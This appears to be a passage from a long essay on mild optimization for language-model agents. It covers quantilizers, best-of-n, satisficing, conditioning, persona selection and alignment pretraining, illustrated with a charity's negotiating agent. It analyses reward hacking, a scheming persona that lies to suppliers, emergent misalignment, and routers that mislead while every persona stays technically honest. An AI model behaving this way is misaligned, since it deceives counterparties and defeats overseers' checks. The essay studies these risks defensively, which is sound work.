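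The quantilizer and the threshold rule have the same worst case, but different characters cause it. Suppose the schemer would ruin a supplier half the time and nobody else ever would. Imitation then ruins a supplier in 2% of negotiations, the quantilizer in 20% and the threshold rule in none. If instead only the negotiator would ruin a supplier half the time, imitation ruins one in 5% of negotiations, the quantilizer in 30% and the threshold rule in 50%. The charity should prefer the threshold rule only if it believes that the harm missed by its score comes mostly from rare characters.

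*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates Goodhart's law with an example in which that belief is true. A model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximizer picks the rare third output, with an acceptability of 0.4. Applied to the same numbers, a threshold of 0.05 excludes the third output and selects the first, with an acceptability of 0.9. A 0.1-quantilizer picks the third output 20% of the time and averages 0.8, and imitation averages about 0.74. If the third output were excellent, the threshold would still exclude it, but the quantilizer would sometimes pick it.

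The quantilizer is less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the model's estimate for the schemer rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the quantilizer plays it 50% of the time instead of 40%, while the threshold rule goes from never playing it to always playing it. Splitting the negotiator into three kinds with the same score makes the threshold rule choose the reformer instead, but doesn't change the quantilizer's choice. But the threshold rule picks one character for a given situation, so the charity can read a few dozen of that character's letters before it lets the agent write to anyone. With the quantilizer, the charity would have to find every character in the top tenth acceptable.

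A quantilizer over actions differs from both because it selects the characters' most profitable actions. Suppose the best-paying 9.6% of negotiations are exactly those that open with a threat to walk away. A quantilizer with q = 0.096 would then open every negotiation with the threat. By the figures from the first section, it would be acting as the schemer 25% of the time, as the negotiator and the reformer 31% each, and as the careful clerk, who rarely makes the threat, 11%. An agent playing the negotiator would make the threat only three times in ten, because its rule doesn't filter out a character's more restrained actions.

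### When the guarantee is worth having

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when a quantilizer beats imitation and maximization. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit part, which the designer has written down as a score, and an implicit part, which the score leaves out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that imitating them loses at most k on average through the implicit part. The reasoning is that people may forget to write down some possible mistakes, but they shouldn't constantly make them.

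If the implicit part can only lower the true value, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average explicit score minus k/q. No other kind of strategy has a better guarantee. Unlike Taylor's theorem alone, the formula also gives a way to choose q. An agent following the threshold rule always plays the negotiator, and the best guarantees for the charity's characters are as follows.

| Hidden loss under imitation (k) | Best q | Quantilizer's guarantee | Threshold rule's guarantee |
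|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | about 1 | 3.6 | −8.0 |

In the top row the quantilizer plays the schemer every time. The risk is limited, because if imitation loses only 0.04 points on average and the schemer appears in 4% of cases, the schemer loses at most 1 point per negotiation. In the bottom row the hidden losses are so large that the charity should just imitate. The threshold rule does worse throughout because its guarantee must hold even if all the hidden loss falls on the character it picked. A higher τ would help a little in the third row, where choosing the reformer guarantees 5.0.

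The calculation changes if the implicit part can also be positive. When hidden gains are unlimited but hidden losses are not, the best guarantee comes from pure maximization or pure imitation, not from anything in between. When both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI notes the practical version of this problem, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The agent may multiply the harms of such actions and lose the benefits that used to balance them.

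Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* turns this into conditions on the task. Outperforming a human demonstrator by a small factor must be enough. The designer must have conveyed everything important through either the score or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make large unseen benefits rarer. The score must also rise steeply enough towards the top to justify the risk of departing from imitation. Carey thinks assuming such limits is unrealistic for a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether any consequential task qualifies. A negotiation over medical supplies is a better candidate, because most of what can go wrong is ordinary and familiar to an experienced negotiator.

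The same essay explains why a penalty for unusual actions is no substitute. An agent that maximizes "score minus a penalty for low probability" still picks a single action, and there is no limit on that action's hidden loss. The threshold rule also picks a single action, but because that action has a base probability of at least τ, its hidden loss is at most k/τ.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored for being far to the right, so an agent trained on the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, and the trained agent fell over. In the third, a pinball game, an agent could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the top fraction of human attempts and outperformed the maximizing agents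 in all three tasks.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, substantially beat imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, but that guarantee concerns the worst case, and a program that learns from 380 recorded games only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

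An older analysis, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), relies on the same assumption as the threshold rule, that trouble is rare. Its agent visits every state of its environment, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a cut-off, and stays there. A few states have a falsely high observed reward. If they are a small enough share of the total, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour is close to zero. A maximizer, by contrast, may well choose a state with a falsely high reward.

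### Quantilizing with a language model

A language model seems to supply the distribution a quantilizer needs, one over things people might do. But Adam Jermyn is pessimistic about combining the two. He concludes that whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. His *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is the source of the earlier warning about deceptive characters turning up among many samples.

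The extra power also takes a lot of computation. Finding an action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and yields log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of candidates, so a thousand samples give only about ten bits. Jermyn suspects that a developer would get more from the same computing power by training a larger model for longer.

One commenter replies that Jermyn is making the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, and it leaves quantilizers with a modest use. The same commenter worries more about an unsafe training distribution than about filtering, and suggests that a developer could avoid the computation needed for repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Another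 commenter notes that if the training data recorded how well each attempt had gone, a developer could ask the model for an attempt in the top 5%.

Carey's more damaging observation, in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), is that a language model answering a prompt is already a quantilizer of sorts, relative to human writing as a whole, and its q is the probability that a human would have written that prompt. This is because the probability of an answer given a prompt is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prompt. If one document in a billion contains the charity's instructions, the model may make its answer up to a billion times as common as it is in human writing. Any guarantee that assumes only that human writing is mostly harmless is then worthless. The threshold rule multiplies this factor by up to 20 more. Its bound is informative only if the model's behaviour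 is already safe given this prompt, which someone has to establish separately.

A sceptic can also argue that quantilizing is just a way of confining an AI by restricting its output, a strategy that many safety researchers had already judged inadequate. Consider a perfect optimizer that may output only n bits. Its best plan makes up at least 1 part in 2ⁿ of all n-bit plans, so a quantilizer over those plans with q = 2⁻ⁿ has to choose that plan or one equally good. Conversely, suppose the optimizer can reproduce a fixed random list of plans. If the list has a few times 2ⁿ entries, it will almost certainly include a plan from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, and the optimizer can give that plan's position in little more than n bits. The two agents are therefore about equally powerful, apart from a small constant number of bits.

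How much this matters depends on q. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 corresponds to just over three bits, but one with q at one in a billion corresponds to about 30, which may be enough to specify something dangerous. The threshold rule fits the description exactly, because naming one of at most twenty characters takes at most 4.3 bits and the model writes everything else.

### Tests of best-of-n selection

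An online reference entry, *Quantilization*, still described the quantilizer in late 2024 as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In practice, developers use best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n answers and a scorer keeps the best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds how far this moves behaviour from the base model. The average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers. Every answer comes from the base model, so best-of-n cannot select an exploit that the model would never produce. Whether it selects a rare one depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and on the number of answers.

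More draws therefore help only up to a point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to locate the point after which a higher score goes with a lower true reward. It also examines a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. In a simulated example with up to 80 draws, soft selection reduced the damage from overrated candidates and kept the reward competitive for a given divergence.

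Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for robot models. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings added eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of scoring error. The results fit the theory of mild optimization, but they also show that the right amount has to be found by experiment and can differ from one scorer to the next.

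*Embedded Agency* warns that a designer who makes this kind of adjustment can see performance improve without seeing the risk grow, until the system fails, possibly all at once. Adjusting the threshold τ carries the same danger. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 would raise the charity's score from 7 to 9, and the charity would see the savings but not the added risk.

### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon described a much older alternative to maximizing, called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a satisficer as having an aspiration level and looking for an option that reaches it. A foraging animal, for example, needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could obtain. The paper studies a learning rule that scores each action by multiplying how often the agent has tried it by how far its results exceed or fall short of the aspiration.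 An action whose results exceed the aspiration becomes more attractive the more the agent uses it, so the agent settles on it. When the aspiration is too high, every action falls short and the agent never stops exploring.

Satisficing can fail as a safety measure because extreme options also count as good enough. If the charity sets the bar at 6, the schemer, the reformer and the negotiator all qualify, and the definition of satisficing gives no reason to prefer the latter two. A satisficer could even meet its target by building a maximizer. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, in which the base distribution keeps strange options unlikely.

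Satisficing sets a minimum on the score, whereas the character rule sets a minimum on plausibility and maximizes the score. A designer could reverse the character rule by choosing the most plausible character whose score is at least S. With S = 7 the charity would again get the expert negotiator, and with S = 6 it would get the reformer. This version never picks a rare character when a more common one scores high enough, and it may suit a charity that is surer of the price it can afford than of the right value for τ.

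SITAlign, a method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies satisficing to language models as they generate text. It maximizes one main objective while requiring others to reach acceptable levels. If plausibility were one of those requirements, the method would have the same form as the character rule. The paper tests several combinations of objectives but leaves open the most important question for safety researchers, which is whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of a flawed reward.

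Aspiration-based designs remove maximization more thoroughly. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose user specifies a range of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The agent has a model of its environment and calculates which expected totals it can still reach from each state. At each step it chooses one candidate action freely. If that action would take the expected total outside the acceptable range, the agent mixes in a counteracting action with just enough probability to bring the average back. It then calculates a new target for the next state and repeats these steps. If the original range was achievable, the algorithm guarantees that the expected total falls within it.

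The guarantee covers only the average score, and very different choices can produce the same average. Suppose the charity wants an expected score of 6.5. Mixing the reformer and the negotiator in equal parts achieves this, but so does tossing a coin between the clerk and the schemer. Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in choosing actions to add safety criteria, such as avoiding states from which the agent could throw its environment into disorder. Another criterion penalizes departures from a default policy, which the agent might learn by observing people. This criterion is the closest the approach comes to the character rule. It would count against the coin toss because the schemer is rare. They advise against minimizing any of these penalties outright, since that would reintroduce extreme optimization, and suggest only making low-penalty actions more likely.

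Their algorithm also needs a finite environment whose workings the agent knows and in which it can never return to an earlier state. Correspondence meets the last condition, because a sent letter can't be taken back, but nobody can list every reply a supplier might write.

### A price on straying from the base distribution

Taylor's ceilings are absolute. A designer may prefer to let the agent depart from the base distribution at a price, which is the idea in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far one distribution lies from another. For an agent's distribution P and a base distribution D it is

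R(P, D) = log( Σ P(a)^α D(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1),

where the order α determines how heavily the largest departures count. The agent maximizes its expected score minus a constant times R. As α grows without limit, R becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/D(a), which is the quantity that Taylor's ceilings restrict, and the best strategy is a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, R becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty in the training of language models. With α near 0 the penalty restrains almost nothing. As a comment on the essay observes, an agent can then put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring action, provided it leaves a sliver on everything else.

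The essay illustrates the main weakness with Sudoku. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI cannot do it in the person's way. Its imitation of the person will rarely produce a correct solution. A quantilizer based on that imitation will fail too, unless q is so low that the bound gives little protection. A lower order α lets the AI solve the puzzle, but then there is little guarantee that it does so as a person would. The character rule has the same weakness whenever the model can describe a skilled character but lacks the skill itself.

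By the same formula, an agent that follows the rule and always plays one character of probability p has a divergence of log(1/p) at every order α, which is about 2.3 for the expert negotiator. The 0.1-quantilizer scores higher, and its divergence is about 2.0 at order 1 and 2.3 at infinite order. Its divergence is never larger than the negotiator's, so a designer cannot defend the threshold rule as a way of staying close to the base distribution.

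### Letting doubt about the score set the limit

Quantilizers treat scores as equally reliable for familiar and untried actions. One recent formulation of soft optimization makes the limit depend on evidence about the scorer. The agent has a range of guesses about the true utility function and a statistical bound on how wrong those guesses are for normal behaviour. It then chooses the distribution over actions that does best in the worst case across all utility functions the bound permits. Better evidence lets the agent optimize harder. In toy calculations, the corresponding values of q ranged from 0.63 down to 0.02.

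The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the calculation also removes top-ranked actions because their estimated utility is too uncertain. This is the strongest connection between mild optimization and the character rule, which excludes the schemer in the same way. Taylor's theorem otherwise makes the character rule look wasteful. The main weakness is that the statistical bound holds only for situations like those the evidence came from. The best distribution is also hard to compute beyond toy problems.

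*AISC team report*, a follow-up to this work, raises the question of why the agent needs a limit at all. An agent with correct beliefs about how unreliable each score was could discount the scores accordingly and maximize the result. Suppose the charity believes that the true values of characters vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Its scorer is usually off by about 1 point for familiar characters but by about 4 for the schemer. If both the values and the errors follow bell curves, the expected true value of the negotiator is 5 + 0.8 × (7 − 5) = 6.6, and that of the schemer is 5 + 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 5.8, so the charity should choose the negotiator and needs no threshold to do so.

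The team concluded that agents cannot count on having such beliefs. The right starting assumptions are hard to specify, the calculations are often intractable, and the actions that look best tend to be those with the least evidence to correct a mistake. An agent that misjudges its own uncertainty and maximizes anyway is following another flawed proxy, so Goodhart's law applies again. For example, if the charity thought that its scorer was off by only 1 point for the schemer as well, the schemer's expected value would be 8.2.

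Some developers have adopted a rougher version of the discount. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each answer's score in best-of-n sampling, with larger penalties for answers that look atypical of the model. This works if the scorer's errors are small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. The threshold τ relies on the same assumption about characters, with no penalty above τ and an unlimited penalty below it. The assumption is poor for any character that is rare but well understood. If the charity had employed one unusually gifted negotiator for years and knew exactly how that person's methods had affected its suppliers, the threshold would still rule the negotiator out.

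## The case against selecting at the moment of action

Thresholds, quantilizers and penalties all restrain a procedure that ranks options while the agent is working. A more radical answer is to remove the procedure, so that no search for a high score can exploit the score's faults during the negotiation. Some researchers would only describe a situation to the model and use its prediction. Others would have developers choose one character during training for the agent to play everywhere. Both approaches depend on a simulator's characters as much as the threshold rule does.

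### Asking for what is likely

Conditioning a model means fixing part of a text and having the model predict the rest. Instead of scoring characters, the charity could write "These letters won a 20% discount from the supplier" and have the model fill in the letters. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Jozdien, suggests that this may be safer than optimizing because it sorts outcomes by how likely they are rather than how good they are. A predictor asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them at a shop, while an optimizer might turn everything within reach into paperclips.

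We can use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the charity's characters after a discount is won. Suppose the clerk would win a 20% discount with probability 0.10, the reformer 0.20, the negotiator 0.40, the schemer 0.70 and the others 0.10. Suppose also that a 60% discount is much rarer, so that the clerk would win one once in 10,000 attempts, the reformer once in 1,000, the negotiator once in 100, the schemer once in five and the others never. For each discount, multiplying these probabilities by the characters' original probabilities and dividing by the total gives the following.

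| Character | No condition | Given a 20% discount | Given a 60% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 55% | 30% | under 1% |
| Reformer | 30% | 33% | 3% |
| Expert negotiator | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| Ruthless schemer | 4% | 15% | 86% |
| All others together | 1% | under 1% | 0% |

The modest request mostly produces ordinary people who did well, but the ambitious one produces the schemer, even though the procedure does not search for the highest score.

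Carey's point about prompts applies to these conditions too. If a condition has probability E, it makes no course of conduct more than 1/E times as likely as before. The 20% discount has a total probability of 0.184, so the limit is about 5. For the 60% discount, the limit is about 107. The charity controls this limit through what it asks for, but may not notice how fast it grows.

### Unlikely requests and unwelcome authors

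Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues developed this approach at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the starting point for later debate. They consider it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Their main example is AI safety research, which they would obtain by having a model predict what human researchers would write in favourable circumstances. Unlike plain imitation, this could produce work better than anything in the training data, because a model can predict what people who have never existed would write.

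The method has a basic limitation because a model's only access to the world is its training data, which Hubinger and colleagues compare to the view from a camera. People can therefore condition on what a text shows but not on what is true. The charity can ask for letters after which the supplier never complained, but that doesn't guarantee the supplier had nothing to complain about, since a frightened supplier also keeps quiet.

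Small changes in a prompt's wording can change which author the model imitates. The team gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a heading for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, and the model replied that no single solution exists. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction to a supposed solution. The second answer was more forthcoming, but nobody could tell from the text whether it was the model's best attempt.

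Their greatest worry is that the most likely author of very good work may be a dangerous AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine by 2022. Similarly, a request for research far beyond what people could produce in the time allowed raises the probability that an AI wrote the research, and that AI may be hostile.

The less likely human beings are to write the text people ask for, the more likely a model is to attribute it to a hostile AI. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a hostile AI already exists and would fake whatever text people condition on. If they ask for text that human beings would write with probability 1 in 100, the model gives about a 1% chance that the hostile AI wrote it. If human beings would write it with probability 1 in 100,000, that chance rises to about 91%. This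 matters even if the model isn't superintelligent because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would.

The paper discusses several remedies. People could condition the model on a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or train it only on text from before AI became common. But no condition on the future can reduce the probability of a hostile AI below the probability that one already exists. People could also split a problem into small tasks that humans might plausibly complete, and run each one separately. They could not feed the answers back in as a starting point, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research taking a year.

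The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring performance under each in turn, and stopping when it no longer improves. For example, the charity could ask for a 10% discount, then 15%, then 20%. A cautious designer could also refuse any condition below a fixed probability, which would apply a plausibility threshold to requests instead of characters.

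Predictions can also influence what they predict. If investors trust a model's forecast that a share price will fall, they sell and make the forecast true. A model that took this effect into account might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict, and a highly predictable world is not generally a good one. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* discusses testing a model only on text that already exists, so that it gains nothing from taking its own influence into account. This restriction would prevent developers from training the model on people's reactions to its answers.

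### A predictor without goals of its own

Even if conditioning works today, a predictor might turn into something else as it becomes more capable. A common argument in AI safety is that capable systems will resolve contradictions among their preferences until they pursue a consistent goal. For example, an agent might pay £1 to exchange supplier A for B, another £1 to exchange B for C, and another to exchange C for A, leaving it with its original supplier and £3 less. Its preferences are incoherent, meaning that no utility function over suppliers can represent them.

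The agent could settle on a fixed ranking of suppliers and pursue the best one, or it could conditionalize, which means treating its preferences as being about what to output given an input. "When you have A and someone offers B, accept" does not contradict "when you have C and someone offers A, accept". A utility function over outputs can represent the whole pattern, so the agent is coherent even though it still loses £3.

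A perfect predictor is already coherent in this way. It continues a story about someone who makes a fortune as faithfully as a story about someone who loses one, so its behaviour shows no preference about money. It also has a vast number of other conditional dispositions, and changing a few of them to serve some goal in the world would make them conflict with the rest. A system that is nearly a perfect predictor may therefore become coherent most easily by predicting better.

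This gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't show that training produces such a system. When a prediction affects whether it comes true, several answers can be equally accurate, and the input doesn't determine which one a model should give. Competition also works against systems that are indifferent to the world. An agent that lets others drain its money has less influence than one that keeps it, even if both are coherent.

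The argument also applies only to the predictor, not to the program that uses it. A program that repeatedly consults a goal-free model and acts on the highest-scoring answer is itself an agent, and it pursues a high score. The threshold rule is a program of this kind. It may leave the model without goals, but the charity's agent as a whole still selects for savings. A defender can fairly answer that the charity does want savings, and that a system with no aim would be useless in a negotiation. Conditioning also keeps the aim, but moves it into the charity's choice of what to ask for.

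### One character for every occasion

Developers of AI assistants rarely rely on conditioning alone. They also train the model to behave as one particular character in every conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of what this training may do. They hold that a model can draw on many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

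The account predicts how the effects of training on a narrow task will spread. Each training example shows a response to some input, and Marks and colleagues expect training to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The account's explanation is that someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, and a malicious character has other bad intentions too.

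In the charity example, one letter that opens with a threat to walk away raises the schemer's probability from 4% to 25%, as the first section calculated. A second such letter from the same writer, in a separate negotiation, raises it to 54%, and a third raises it to 74%. A developer who trained the model on threatening letters and wanted only firmer openings might therefore also get the schemer's lies.

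The best evidence for this reading is that training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. Researchers call adding such a request inoculation prompting. In the charity's case, if the instructions ask for a threat and every character would comply, a threatening letter is no evidence of which character wrote it, so the probabilities don't change. A theory that training on bad outputs simply makes other bad outputs more likely would not predict this difference.

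Training can also change a character through description alone. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though the training had included no examples of Pangolin responding in German.

Studies of models' internal workings also suggest that post-training mostly adjusts traits that are already there. One group found an internal pattern that strongly controlled misbehaviour in a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through narrow training. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting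 the activity along its direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the same traits in the finished assistant.

Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say that post-training merely conditions the original predictor. They cite research that found some internal features unique to post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. They also warn that current tools may be better at detecting features left over from pretraining than features that post-training created.

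### What else might be choosing

If everything the system does comes from the Assistant character, developers only have to make the Assistant safe. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this is the case. At one extreme, the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism that picks which character to play.

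The best-plausible-character rule is a hand-built router. Marks and colleagues imagine a model whose training rewards keeping users engaged. It could learn to switch between characters according to how well each holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. The charity's selector likewise favours savings even when it chooses a negotiator who values fair dealing more.

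A router can deceive even when every character it plays is honest. Marks and colleagues give the example of developers training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully says they don't know. Similarly, suppose a supplier asks the charity's agent for the highest price it would pay. A selector that runs before each message could assign the reply to a character who hasn't been told the figure. Every character would pass a test of honesty, but the supplier would still end up with a false belief. Choosing one character for the whole negotiation would prevent this.

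They argue that the router in a trained model would probably be crude compared with the model's characters, and that its aims would be easy to guess from the training. A hand-built selector has the further advantage that its designer can read its code. But nothing ensures that the selector stays crude, and as the charity's scorer gets better at forecasting results, more of the system's intelligence lies outside any character.

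One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can influence text other than its own. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would ask a harmless question about dice if it landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect appeared across many pairs of tasks, whereas the pretrained version of the model typically gave each side about 50%.

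The result doesn't settle whether the model has acquired preferences of its own or training has strengthened the Assistant's traits in every character. Either way, it matters for the threshold rule, which needs unbiased probabilities. If post-training can shift the predicted outcome of a coin flip towards what the Assistant prefers, it may also shift the estimated probability of a schemer.

### Giving the model better examples

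Selecting a character in training works only as well as the characters available. Once a model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, it may draw on descriptions of AIs in its training data, including the many murderous ones in fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such material affects behaviour. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

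The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, a model might have to decide whether its successor should be loyal to its developers' aims or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

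| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% |

Training on good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that in many of their documents an AI considers the harmful option and decides against it, which a model trained on filtered data would rarely have seen. The difference also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

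In terms of the mixture formula, the experiment changed the base distribution for a situation in which the speaker is an AI. The documents may have moved probability from treacherous AI characters to trustworthy ones, or they may have changed what a typical AI character does. A test that records only the chosen option can't distinguish between these explanations. The questions are also far simpler than real work. Good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the team later trained them on narrow bad data, so new evidence can evidently overturn a prior in favour of good characters.

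Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and wrote the desired character into the training data. They inserted a short comment into about 10% of the documents. By volume, half of these documents were harmful and half were a random sample of harmless ones. In each comment, the character responded in the first person to what it had just read, guided by a written constitution. A special marker before each comment showed that this character was speaking. Post-training then used the same marker for the Assistant, so that the finished model would adopt the character. The comments added only about 0.55% to the training text.

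Minder and colleagues compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining with models that saw them only near the end, and gave both the same post-training. The early models followed the constitution better and chose safer actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. They also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the late models put learning and creativity first. The early models' advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger model had also trained on five times as much text. The late models were at least as good at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

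This seems to conflict with the finding of Tice and colleagues that developers can add good examples late. After post-training, their model that saw good examples throughout training chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that saw them only in an extra final 1% of training. The two teams used different texts and tests, so both results may be right. Perhaps late training can change what an AI character does in familiar dilemmas, but a consistent set of values takes longer to form.

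The early models lost much of their advantage when the post-training data did not match the character in the comments. A model can therefore contain a good character without acting as that character. The threshold rule offers another way to reach it, by selecting it directly from the list. But a selector can only choose among characters that pretraining has put in the model, so a charity that uses the rule has as much reason to care about training data as anyone else.

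### Four constitutions and what carried over

The second section used the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues with four constitutions as evidence that models learn traits in bundles. The experiment also shows how much carries over and for which characters. Before safety training, their model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 dangerous requests. The table gives the figures after training on 500 safety examples, which either covered many kinds of danger or came from a single category.

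| Constitution | Many categories | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate to humans | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the weakest narrow training cut harmful answers by more than half. Training the duty-based model only on illegal acts reduced its rate of harmful answers to misinformation requests from 90.7% to 15.2%, even though its training examples included no such requests.

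Del Pinal and colleagues measured the models' ethical outlooks with 360 questions. Before safety training, the model agreed with 61% of the utilitarian statements and 63% of those about duty. After broad training on the consequentialist constitution, the figures were 82% and 13%. After broad training on duty, they were 16% and 63%. The two trained models had learned to refuse similar requests but gave very different answers to the ethical questions.

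The shift towards particular characters is real but may be shallower than it looks. The training answers were rewritten to fit each constitution, so they probably contained some of its vocabulary. A model that had picked up phrases about duties or consequences could score well on the questionnaire without reasoning like a Kantian or a utilitarian. We can learn little from the virtue results about movement in either direction, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue. The broadly trained subordinate model agreed with only a third of the statements about deferring to authority, largely because it hedged so much.

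The ranking also changed with the training. The virtue model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was the safest after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test a character on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Likewise, if the charity's scorer ranks characters by their letters to well-known suppliers, the winner may not be the best one for writing to a supplier in a crisis.

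### Training selects too

A defender of the threshold rule can reply that training is also a selector, and a less transparent one. Someone still chooses what to reward, and the training still moves probability towards whatever earns it. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result about reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for straying from the original model. In the ideal case, such training has the same effect as a Bayesian update. If it acts on whole characters, each one's new probability is proportional to

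P(c|x) exp(s(c)/β),

where s(c) is the character's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With the charity's scores and β = 2, the schemer's probability rises from 4% to 21%. With β = 1 it is 55%, and with β = 0.5 it is 94%. No value of β excludes the schemer, and a developer who halves it has no obvious sign that the system now mostly plays a different character.

We also can't tell from a reward which character it has selected. Training for helpfulness might produce a helpful AI or, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, one that pretends to be helpful, since both earn the same reward. They are also unsure whether a model remains a predictor after such training or becomes an agent that pursues the reward. The threshold rule at least produces a list of candidates with a probability and a score for each. The charity can see that the schemer missed the threshold by one percentage point and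 ask whether that margin is enough.

Developers who select a character in training can test it for months before anyone relies on it, and they can use a failure in one conversation to anticipate problems in all the others. The threshold rule may pick a character nobody has examined in the middle of a negotiation. A supplier can also try to influence a selector that runs during the talks, for example by writing letters that make a gullible negotiator look like the best choice. The supplier cannot influence training that has already finished in this way, unless the system keeps learning after its release.

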